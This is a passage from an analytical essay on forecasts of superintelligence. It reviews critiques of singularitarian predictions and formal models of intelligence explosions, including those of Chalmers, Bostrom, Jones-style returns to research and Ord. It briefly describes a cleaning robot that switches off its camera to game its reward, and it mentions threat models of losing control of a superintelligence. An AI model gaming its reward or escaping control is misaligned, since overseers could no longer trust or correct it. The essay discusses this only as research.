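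Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the predicted dates lay 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. A common explanation is that someone who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and won't have to face a failed prediction during their career. That explanation also relies on a motive, but one that has more to do with reputation than with death.

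The institute that paid for this database employed some of the people whom critics accused of wishful thinking, but it made the spreadsheet public, and outsiders found problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that were not about general AI, and some that the original researchers seemed to have collected in a biased way. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained. AI Impacts then calculated the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If everybody expected AI on their own eightieth birthday, the correlation would be −1, because each extra year of age would take a year off the forecast. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age made practically no difference.

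Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' dates looked just like those of amateurs rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. They therefore counted Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each as both an expert and an amateur. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. It does not affect the lifespan test, which did not use that column.

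Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by occupation. Researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their forecasts, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. So the people most invested in the idea were also the most likely to choose this convenient range. But the groups are very small, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cautions that the whole pattern rests on a limited dataset.

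Even a clear result on human-level AI might not test Maes's claim, because a machine that can do a person's job does not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but could still hold for mind uploading, which Maes had studied. Prisco is one exception, since he expected uploading to come too late for him. AI Impacts also proposed testing for wishful thinking more directly by checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner than people who think it will be bad.

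### People who dread what they predict

Many people who expect a superintelligence think it will kill them. MIRI now considers this the default outcome, and nobody wishes for it. In Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow called the singularity the apocalypse that ends the human race "in rapture and joy", and borrowed the writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture of the nerds". The joke fits someone who hopes to live for ever as software, but it doesn't fit MIRI's forecast.

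Critics can answer that a forecast of doom flatters the people who believe it. If the world is about to end and only a few people have noticed, those few are the most important people alive. Carrico similarly complains about small groups who think they must save the world. A grim forecast might also be calming. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* reports experiments in which people who felt they had lost control became more willing to believe that psychics can foresee the future, and this belief restored some of their sense of control. The experiments did not involve AI. If the effect extends to ordinary forecasts, any confident view of the future should be comforting, including the view that nothing much will happen.

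The point about flattery is probably partly right, since movements that expect a catastrophe do attract people who like to feel important. But it adds another motive to a diagnosis that already covered both hope and dread. Because the diagnosis can fit whatever believers say, their statements are not evidence for it.

The critique is testable only if it rules something out. If believers are after attention, for example, the dates they announce in public should be earlier, and so more exciting, than those they give without an audience. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. The typical date was clearly later in about half of the surveys than in the statements, and about the same in the rest. Among AI researchers outside the AGI field, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in email interviews. Overall, the difference was roughly a decade.

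This ten-year gap may be the closest we have to a measure of how much motive matters. Part of it need not come from exaggeration, because people who sincerely expect AI soon have more reason to speak up. Ten years matters a great deal to someone planning a career or a law, but much less to the question of whether superintelligence is possible. Even the latest of the surveys gave a median date within this century.

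If people tend to believe what they want to be true, as the critique claims, then those who dread superintelligence have a motive to doubt that it is coming. When they believe in it anyway, their word should count for more, but only if they have something to lose by believing it. A university researcher whose colleagues would laugh at the idea is a better witness than someone whose salary, friends and reputation all depend on believing in the danger, however sincere that person's dread.

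### No citations, no grants

Carrico also made an argument that did not rely on psychology. In April 2009 he told a singularitarian on his blog that hardly anyone outside the movement took the claims of Kurzweil, Drexler, Moravec or Yudkowsky seriously. He suggested checking a citation index, a database that shows how often scholars cite one another's work. He added in a reply to Anissimov that their projects had no serious grant money and that none of them was a leader in a real scientific field.

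People who know little about a subject have to rely on those who know more, so if specialists ignore a claim about their own field, that is some evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on the state of the field at the time, and the field of machine intelligence has changed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A leading journal in the field published the study as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

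Critics such as Carrico can no longer dismiss human-level AI as a fringe idea, but the survey result is only weak evidence that the idea is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, since it has never arrived, and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. *2025 in ai predictions*, part of a yearly review on LessWrong, found that most of the forecasts for 2025 in an informal sample had overestimated progress.

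Support has grown only for the forecasts about machine intelligence. Carrico's 2009 posts also attacked uploading and molecular manufacturing, and a survey about machines doing human work doesn't support either. A researcher can expect computers to outperform people by 2047 without expecting to be uploaded to one.

### Laboratories and universities

Predicting human-level AI is also a weaker claim than predicting an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked specialists about the explosion itself in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profit organisations.

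The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process could reinforce itself, and whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea. They also asked how often colleagues discussed the subject and how the risk compared with other risks from AI. They promised anonymity, so the researchers had much less to gain from saying something striking.

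Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could go on improving themselves. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, for instance because computing hardware may run short. So at least 14 doubted explosive growth without clearly dismissing self-improvement. They were the majority in this study, but they fit neither of Carrico's two groups, believers and outsiders.

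These numbers cannot show what share of all AI researchers think this way, though the study is better evidence of how specialists reason. Some interviewees were recruited because they had written about intelligence explosions, and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the research. People who find the subject silly probably ignored the invitation. One of the three researchers did the main analysis alone. For the charts, he had the AI system Claude sort the interviews into categories. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies that the study counts as leading.

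Most of the company researchers thought the path to automated AI research was fairly clear and would need only step-by-step improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. At the companies, researchers discussed the subject regularly, and managers encouraged this. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about it. Interviewees who knew the field in China, Germany and Britain described similar scepticism there. Carrico's argument from marginality therefore still had some force in 2025, at least in universities.

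Experience, selection and money may each explain part of the difference. One researcher with a company background recalled that insiders had watched several years of progress and seen each year's objections turn out to be false. Several interviewees said that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

One interviewee, a start-up founder, said that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage their investors' expectations. More sceptical interviewees said that this rewards exaggeration. In some ways, money explains the forecasts better than the fear of death does. It fits the finding that people inside the companies are more confident, and it applies to employees who have never thought about immortality. It explains the warnings less well, since calling a product dangerous does not usually attract investors. A critic can reply that danger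 makes a product sound powerful, but then one motive would again be used to explain opposite statements.

Academics have interests of their own. One company researcher said people in universities feel they cannot talk about such things without losing funding. A professor said academics who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. Interviewees also worried that automated research would make researchers like themselves irrelevant, which gives them a reason to hope the automation won't work.

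The four people who had left the companies had seen the work from inside but no longer drew a salary from it. If inside knowledge makes company researchers confident, those who left should be nearly as confident as those who stayed, but if the salary does, their confidence should have faded. Field and colleagues found that the four had mixed views on the path ahead. The answers of four people, some of whom may still own shares, cannot settle the matter, but the answers of a few hundred former employees to the same questions might.

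## The charge of retreat to ordinary engineering

Showing that people have a motive to believe a forecast does not refute it, but Carrico also had an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. The charge of retreat is that advocates, when challenged, defend only ordinary engineering claims and later return to the claim that a superintelligent AI will end history. If the charge is true, believers' motives hardly matter, because the argument they win is only about engineering.

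Carrico made this charge most fully in August 2009. Anissimov had written on his blog that superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance were "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Carrico replied on Amor Mundi that Anissimov sometimes wrote as though the three were just more ambitious versions of everyday healthcare, coding and manufacturing. He thought the comparison gave belief in them an undeserved "cozy coloration of plausibility".

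### A dilemma for the advocate

Carrico offered Anissimov two ways of explaining himself, both bad. Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs like this:

1. Advocates of superintelligence mean either better software, including better security and usability, or some further project.
2. If they mean better software, nearly everyone already agrees with them, and nobody needs a movement to promote it.
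3. If they mean a further project, everyday work on software does not support it, and they cannot claim the authority of science for it.
4. So advocates are either saying nothing distinctive or saying something that ordinary engineering does not support.

Carrico's wording also covers medicine and manufacturing. A little later he adds network security and usable software, important problems that he says nobody solves any faster by believing in a superintelligence. Citing the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he also says that talk of AI had inspired a lot of bad software. By 2013 Carrico was accusing believers of having "abducted and hyperbolized" such problems. Unlike the charge of retreat, which explains how the large claim survives an argument, this charge of inflation explains how the claim gets started.

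Better software could need a movement even if nearly everyone wants it. Nearly everyone wants clean water, and people still set up charities to provide it. But those charities don't ask their donors to believe anything strange, which is roughly Carrico's point.

The third step is the weak one. Carrico described the further project as "at odds with" everyday practice, but everyday work can support a claim about a project that goes far beyond it if somebody supplies a premise connecting the two. In 1939 physicists in Paris and New York measured how many neutrons a uranium nucleus gives off when it splits. This was routine laboratory work, but it bore directly on whether anyone could build an atomic bomb, because a chain reaction needs each split to cause at least one more on average.

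Carrico did ask for something like this. In April 2009, also on Amor Mundi, he wrote that because believers were making the extraordinary claims, they had to convince sceptics in terms that sceptics could understand and check. He predicted that an honest translation into those terms would leave only mainstream support for well-funded, well-regulated science. But at least one other claim survives, which is that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It can be stated without religious language, and it goes beyond mainstream support for science, since many well-informed people dispute it.

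### The tower and the pleasant land

The manoeuvre already had a name when Carrico wrote. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, called a set of beliefs a "motte and bailey doctrine" after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is land enclosed by a ditch. People want to live there but can hold off only a few attackers. The motte is a dank stone tower on a mound, which they can defend against almost anyone. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim and the motte is a dull one that is hard to refute. Defenders fall back on the dull claim when a critic presses them, then return to the exciting one when the critic leaves.

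Shackel, a philosopher, invented the term to attack postmodernists, and one of his chief examples is Michel Foucault's theory of truth. Carrico had been urging Anissimov to read Foucault and more than a dozen other theorists to learn what others already knew about technology enthusiasts.

Carrico's dilemma is about what a claim means, so a critic can apply it to a single sentence. Shackel's diagnosis requires evidence that a doctrine's defenders switch between a bolder claim and a more modest one over time. He calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal", but only because people who know the doctrine can then see its defenders switching. Without that evidence, a critic has shown only that someone holds two beliefs, one bolder than the other.

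Shackel later explained on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, that he had used the term for a body of claims, not a faulty argument. The term can therefore apply to a group in which some members push the exciting claim while others give them cover by defending the dull one. This makes the charge harder to escape, but also easier to abuse. A researcher who worries about badly behaved chatbots does not have to answer for Kurzweil's hopes of immortality unless the two hold the same doctrine.

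Scott Alexander used singularitarians as an example of a "motte and bailey" in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In his version, the dull claim is that technology will one day become too strange to imagine, which few people would deny, and the exciting claim is that there will be an intelligence explosion. Neither claim is about ordinary engineering. Alexander also described the opposite trick, "weak-manning", in which a critic picks an unusually foolish believer and treats that person's view as everyone's. People who know both terms can accuse each other of these tricks indefinitely. He recommends arguing about one specific proposition, so that everyone notices when somebody changes the subject.

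### What Anissimov wrote

Carrico wrote up his exchanges with Anissimov himself, mixing quotations with his own summaries, and some of the most damaging phrases are his.

In Amor Mundi's *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (September 2007), Carrico quoted Anissimov as puzzled that someone who did not believe technology could cause "extreme, sweeping, transformative change" should mix with people who did. Carrico answered that he did believe in such change and that this was not what he meant by "superlative". Anissimov had stated his view so broadly that his critic agreed with it, much as in Alexander's example. Anissimov also made the modest claim that poverty, neglected disease and militarism would need both political and technological solutions. But he went on to defend Drexler's molecular manufacturing, telling Carrico that one either accepts the possibility or doesn't. Carrico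 accepted that it was logically possible but asked "So what?", since countless other outcomes are possible too.

In the comments, an anonymous reader argued that an AI more capable than people might also be better at foreseeing the consequences of its actions. The reader asked Carrico to object to the prediction itself rather than to the people who made it. Carrico told singularitarians to turn their attention to "actually-existing malware". He was kinder to people who hoped to live forever, because they might at least increase spending on medical research and so improve ordinary healthcare.

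The October exchange, which appears on the same page as *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, is clearer still. In the lines Carrico quotes, Anissimov says that technologies for enhancing intelligence will arrive and that only the timing is uncertain. He says that if they produce a superintelligence, people have a moral duty to make it as likely as possible that it cares about all of humanity. He compares the danger to that posed by the few thousand Europeans who enslaved millions with only somewhat better technology. The "Robot God who will solve all of our problems" is Carrico's phrase. Carrico accuses singularitarians of "glomming on to a few scattered software and robotic security problems", but he is the one who keeps raising them.

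Anissimov did not retreat in the 2009 post either. In *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*, an abridged reprint on the longevity website Fight Aging!, he defines superintelligence as a being "smarter than humans in every domain", which is clearly more than a plan to improve software. The comparison with everyday coding is Carrico's reading of him.

Anissimov did shift between saying that superintelligence could happen and saying that it would. He wrote that it might take decades or longer, "but it does seem possible". A few sentences later, he called all three aims "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress". That condition is too vague to justify moving from possible to inevitable. Carrico attacked the word "inevitable". The record supports a charge of shifting between these two claims better than the charge of retreating to engineering.

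Anissimov came closest to a retreat in a comment under Carrico's reply, where he argued that research on the biochemistry of ageing was a good investment even if it never led to an indefinite lifespan. This is an open fallback, because he did not use the modest result as evidence for the large one. He also protested that he was "too lazy to front" and meant everything he said. He could concede points to critics, and The New Atlantis noted with some satisfaction that he had credited its writers with showing him a problem in transhumanist thinking. When he added that the organisations Carrico feared had little money or influence, someone answered with a 2004 message from a singularitarian mailing list, whose writer said that anyone not frightened by the Singularity Institute was not taking it seriously.

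### Between the two horns

Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, had rejected the choice some months before Carrico put it to Anissimov. In Cannon's account, Carrico thought that transhumanism without its exaggerations would be nothing more than Carrico's own politics, a commitment to universal healthcare and reproductive choice. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, replied that some theologies have a God who is still progressing, and so escape the usual objections to absolute power and knowledge without becoming humanism. He argued that a transhumanist can likewise give up absolutes and remain a transhumanist.

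Cannon is right that there are more than two options, but the one he adds is an attitude, and his reply does not mention AI. He says that religious feeling and myth move people who would otherwise do nothing, and he bets that movements like his will outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". Carrico could accept all of this, since he thinks such movements are really about feeling and fellowship.

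A commenter on the August post, who signed himself Mitchell, had a better candidate. He thought that Yudkowsky, Drexler and the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey were generally right about what technology could do, but that their followers were prone to "all sorts of derangement". He condensed Carrico's critique into the slogan that nobody can escape finitude, error or politics. So he accepted the factual forecast but not the promise of transcendence. Carrico asked whether he wanted a slower approach to "the techno-godhood project", which was funny but did not answer him. A machine that outdoes every human engineer would be more than an improved web browser, but it would not be a god, because it would still make mistakes, run out of electricity and have owners who quarrel.

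### A robot and a vase

In 2009 the charge concerned bloggers, but it would be more serious if it applied to people who build AI systems. The obvious test case is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They noted that public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. They thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

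"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away. While learning to mop, it might try putting the wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

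Singularitarians warned of a machine that might end history, and people laughed. A few years later, researchers with similar worries were writing about a robot that might break a vase. A suspicious reader could call this a retreat, but the large claim came back. By 2024 Amodei, who now ran Anthropic, was writing about radical AI futures himself. He advised others to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because it made people take the claims less seriously, but he made clear that he was not questioning whether the technologies were possible or likely. He also called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", a criticism close to Carrico's.

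"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledges the larger worry and gives a reason for setting it aside. It does not present its example of a robot knocking over a vase as evidence that a superintelligence is coming. The turn to engineering problems came partly from a change of audience, since people who train neural networks were more likely to read about faulty rewards than about the end of the human era. It came more from the fact that these problems can be tested. An experimenter can give a simulated robot a faulty reward and see whether a remedy works, but nobody can do that with a superintelligence. The paper expects these problems to grow more important as AI systems become more capable, and suggests that solving them would help against long-term risks as well as immediate ones, but it does little to show this.

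### Dropping the word and keeping the claim

The Singularity Institute's change of name in 2013 looks more like a retreat, because it dropped the word that critics mocked, but the official reason was commercial. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the institute had agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. *The Singularity Wars*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the university paid for the whole "Singularity" brand because its graduates were saying that they had been "at Singularity".

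Image also mattered to MIRI. In its *March Newsletter* (2013), the director cited market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from 2013 the institute put less effort into publicity and more into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. This was not a move towards ordinary engineering, since the mathematics has little to do with work such as network security.

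Since then, the large claim has become respectable enough for the heads of leading AI laboratories to make it in public. Transhumanists still make it too. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity and Superhappiness*, a manifesto on his website HedWeb, Pearce (2026) looks forward to AI that watches over every cubic metre of the biosphere, so that wild animals need no longer starve or be killed by predators.

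People who say such things openly are not retreating, but a critic can still accuse them of presenting ordinary software from the start as a first instalment of something much bigger. The linguist Emily Bender comes close to this in an encyclopedia entry of June 2026, which Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR Round 2* quotes. She writes that no coherent set of technologies corresponds to the phrase "artificial intelligence", and that nothing sold under that name lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" made for it. This is a fair complaint about a loose word, and an advocate can meet it by naming a particular system and saying what it can do.

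### The continuity reply

Advocates answer charges of retreat and borrowing with the continuity reply, which is that today's engineering problems are early, small cases of the problem a superintelligence would pose. The robot that switches off its camera goes wrong because it does what its designers measured, which differs from what they wanted. The difference would be just as large if the robot were cleverer, but the robot would find more ways to exploit it and could do more damage. People who learn to deal with the robot are therefore learning something about dealing with a superintelligence.

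In the P2P Foundation extracts, Carrico accepts that any machine intelligence would grow out of everyday technical work, but not that thinking about it in advance helps with that work. He is probably right about most network engineers, but the continuity reply starts from today's problem and draws a conclusion about the distant machine. That machine could still be dangerous even if thinking about it doesn't help engineers with their current work.

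The continuity reply is too easy to make. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, liked the joke that the first ape to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing a tree is a small case of leaving the ground, but no amount of practice at it produces a rocket. An advocate has to explain why the same causes will still operate in a far more capable machine.

This suggests that defending a small claim in place of a large one is honest if the speaker names the premise that links them and lets other people check it. The physicists of 1939 would pass this test, because they could say how many neutrons a chain reaction needed and then count them. Amodei and his colleagues pass in part, because they outlined the link but left most of the checking to others. Anissimov's case for superintelligence fails even though he never hid the large claim, because nobody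 can check whether civilisation is progressing in the required way. A speaker who passes is arguing fairly, but the premise may still be false.

Superintelligence needs a separate premise for each of the everyday tasks.

| Everyday task | Large claim | Premise to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | AI systems will set off an intelligence explosion | Their help speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or computing hardware |
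| Network security | People could lose control of a superintelligence | Keeping intruders out of a network is a small case of keeping control of an AI that already works inside it |
| Making software usable | A superintelligence might pursue aims that nobody intended | Getting a program to do what its user means is a small case of alignment, and remains difficult as programs become more capable |

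Only the premise about software supports the forecast that a superintelligence is coming. That premise would be in doubt if AI systems wrote most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research. The premises about security and usability support the warning about what such a machine might do, and both could be true even if nobody ever builds one. They would look weaker if defences designed for human intruders worked just as well against a capable AI inside the system, or if programs that understood their users better also became reliably safer in situations their makers had never tried.

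## How the intelligence explosion argument works

The software premise is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion because an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

That conclusion needs more support than he gave it. It takes thousands of engineers to design a modern computer, so a machine slightly cleverer than the best of them might still do worse than all of them working together. And even if each machine can design a better successor, the improvements might shrink with each generation.

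### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in numbered steps after speaking at the Singularity Summit in 2009. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

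1. People will build AI within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

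Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification. He supported equivalence mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings. The AI systems of the 2020s got their abilities from training on data rather than from copying brains, so equivalence no longer depends on that argument. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Extension is fairly easy to accept, since there is no obvious reason why a method that reached human level would stop exactly there.

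The argument depends mainly on amplification. Chalmers defends it with his proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If, for example, every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth generation is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is only four-fifths of the one before (10 per cent, then 8, then 6.4), no machine ever gets more than about 63 per cent above the starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

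Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machines never had the capacity in the first place, and he thinks the choice matters little. The choice matters more now, because a shortage of computing hardware is one of the main reasons for doubting the explosion. If the shortage counts as a defeater, Chalmers's conclusion remains true even if the explosion never happens, because he predicts an explosion only if there are no defeaters.

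### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how fast the step from human level to superintelligence would be. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he modelled the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

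Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When people do all the work, optimisation power depends on their number and skill. Once the system does most of the work, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence.

How fast intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance. If a system does all its own improving, doubling its intelligence doubles the effort put into improving it. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage. If recalcitrance falls, the monthly percentage rises and growth is faster than exponential.

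"Accelerating growth" can mean growing by a larger amount each month or by a larger percentage each month. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the difference is enormous. At a steady 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In the model that Bostrom used as an illustration, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

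The ratio helps organise the question but doesn't give a value for recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low because a new human-level system could quickly read the internet or move onto much more hardware. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that developers would probably have used up these easy gains on the way to human level. The reader was largely right, since AI companies have already trained their systems on much of the internet and bought as many chips as they could get. The reader concluded that the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on a huge rise in optimisation power. That would require a single project to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does, and the reader found Bostrom's reasons for expecting this too vague.

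### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

Recent versions of the argument measure research labour instead of intelligence. They describe a loop in which more capable AI systems do more of the work of AI research, that research finds better algorithms, and those algorithms produce even more capable systems from the same chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when engineers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing. By one simple measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by that factor.

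Counting labour also fills the gap in Good's argument between one clever machine and thousands of engineers, because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

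### Deriving the condition

Whether such a workforce sets off an explosion depends on how much more it discovers as it grows. Economists describe this with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is 0.6.

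The standard formula comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it is:

efficiency gained per month = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. A constant in front sets the units and is left out of the steps below. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of research output with respect to labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If it is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount of efficiency every month, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking as efficiency rises.

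The condition for an explosion follows in a few steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is L^λ × A^(−β).
2. If L stays fixed and β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises. A human workforce of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress, and keeping up the pace takes more and more people.
3. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so L equals A times some constant k.
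4. Putting kA in place of L gives a growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ−β).
5. This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that λ/β is greater than 1.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When r is above 1, research labour grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress speeds up. When r is below 1, progress slows down, and when r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for a different number, 1 + λ − β, but progress still speeds up when that number is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

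The third step contains a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. It is plausible if better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, since halving that compute lets the same chips run twice as many systems. But better algorithms may instead reduce the compute needed for training, which lets a company train better systems rather than run more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the value of the workforce rises in proportion to those gains in capability, which they call "potentially questionable". The value could rise more or less than proportionally. One brilliant researcher, for example, may achieve what a million mediocre ones cannot. Ord adds that a model in which A stands only for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same quality. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the workers could also work on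 making AI more intelligent.

### A worked example

When AI supplies the labour, each doubling of efficiency takes (1/2)^(λ−β) times as long as the one before. With β set at 1, λ equals r. Each doubling then takes about 13 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 23 per cent more if r is 0.7. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
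| Length of the first doubling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Time for all ten | 30.3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Time for any number of doublings | No limit | No limit | Never more than 7.7 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency currently doubles about every four and a half months. If the first doubling takes that long, ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by 1,024, take about two years and two months at r = 1.2 and more than eleven years at r = 0.7. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency keeps rising indefinitely, but its percentage growth rate falls.

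At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them together take less than 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the upper limit on the total is just under three years.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. In the example, λ is 1.2, a generous assumption, since it means twice as many researchers find more than twice as much. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 7 per cent shorter than the last, and the total time approaches a limit of nearly 15 times the length of the first doubling. People who agree on r can therefore disagree by years about how long an explosion would take.

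### Why the formula reaches infinity

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. Chan and colleagues explain that it cannot, because some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available, and chip speed is limited. These limits mean that r must fall below 1 at some point.

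The infinity comes from extending a curve beyond the range in which it applies. In 1960 researchers fitted such a curve to the history of world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. Thorstad uses this case to argue that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that rapid growth will last while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. Ord agrees that the curve must fail somewhere, but points out that it could fit well until AI is vastly more capable than it is today. On that view, an infinite value means only that something the model leaves out must take over before that date.

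Ord thinks the formula leaves out the fact that improvement comes in rounds. It treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately helped to produce the next one. But a better training method doesn't help an AI doing research until someone has trained a new system with it. Similarly, when a microphone is thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

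He calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If a round can never take less than, say, an hour, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite, though it could still grow faster than any exponential.

Ord expects generation times to have a minimum. He thinks it plausible that progress will speed up as machines replace people and generations get shorter, continue for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off. This is less dramatic than the formula, but not necessarily safer. If AI made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

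### Adding up the loops

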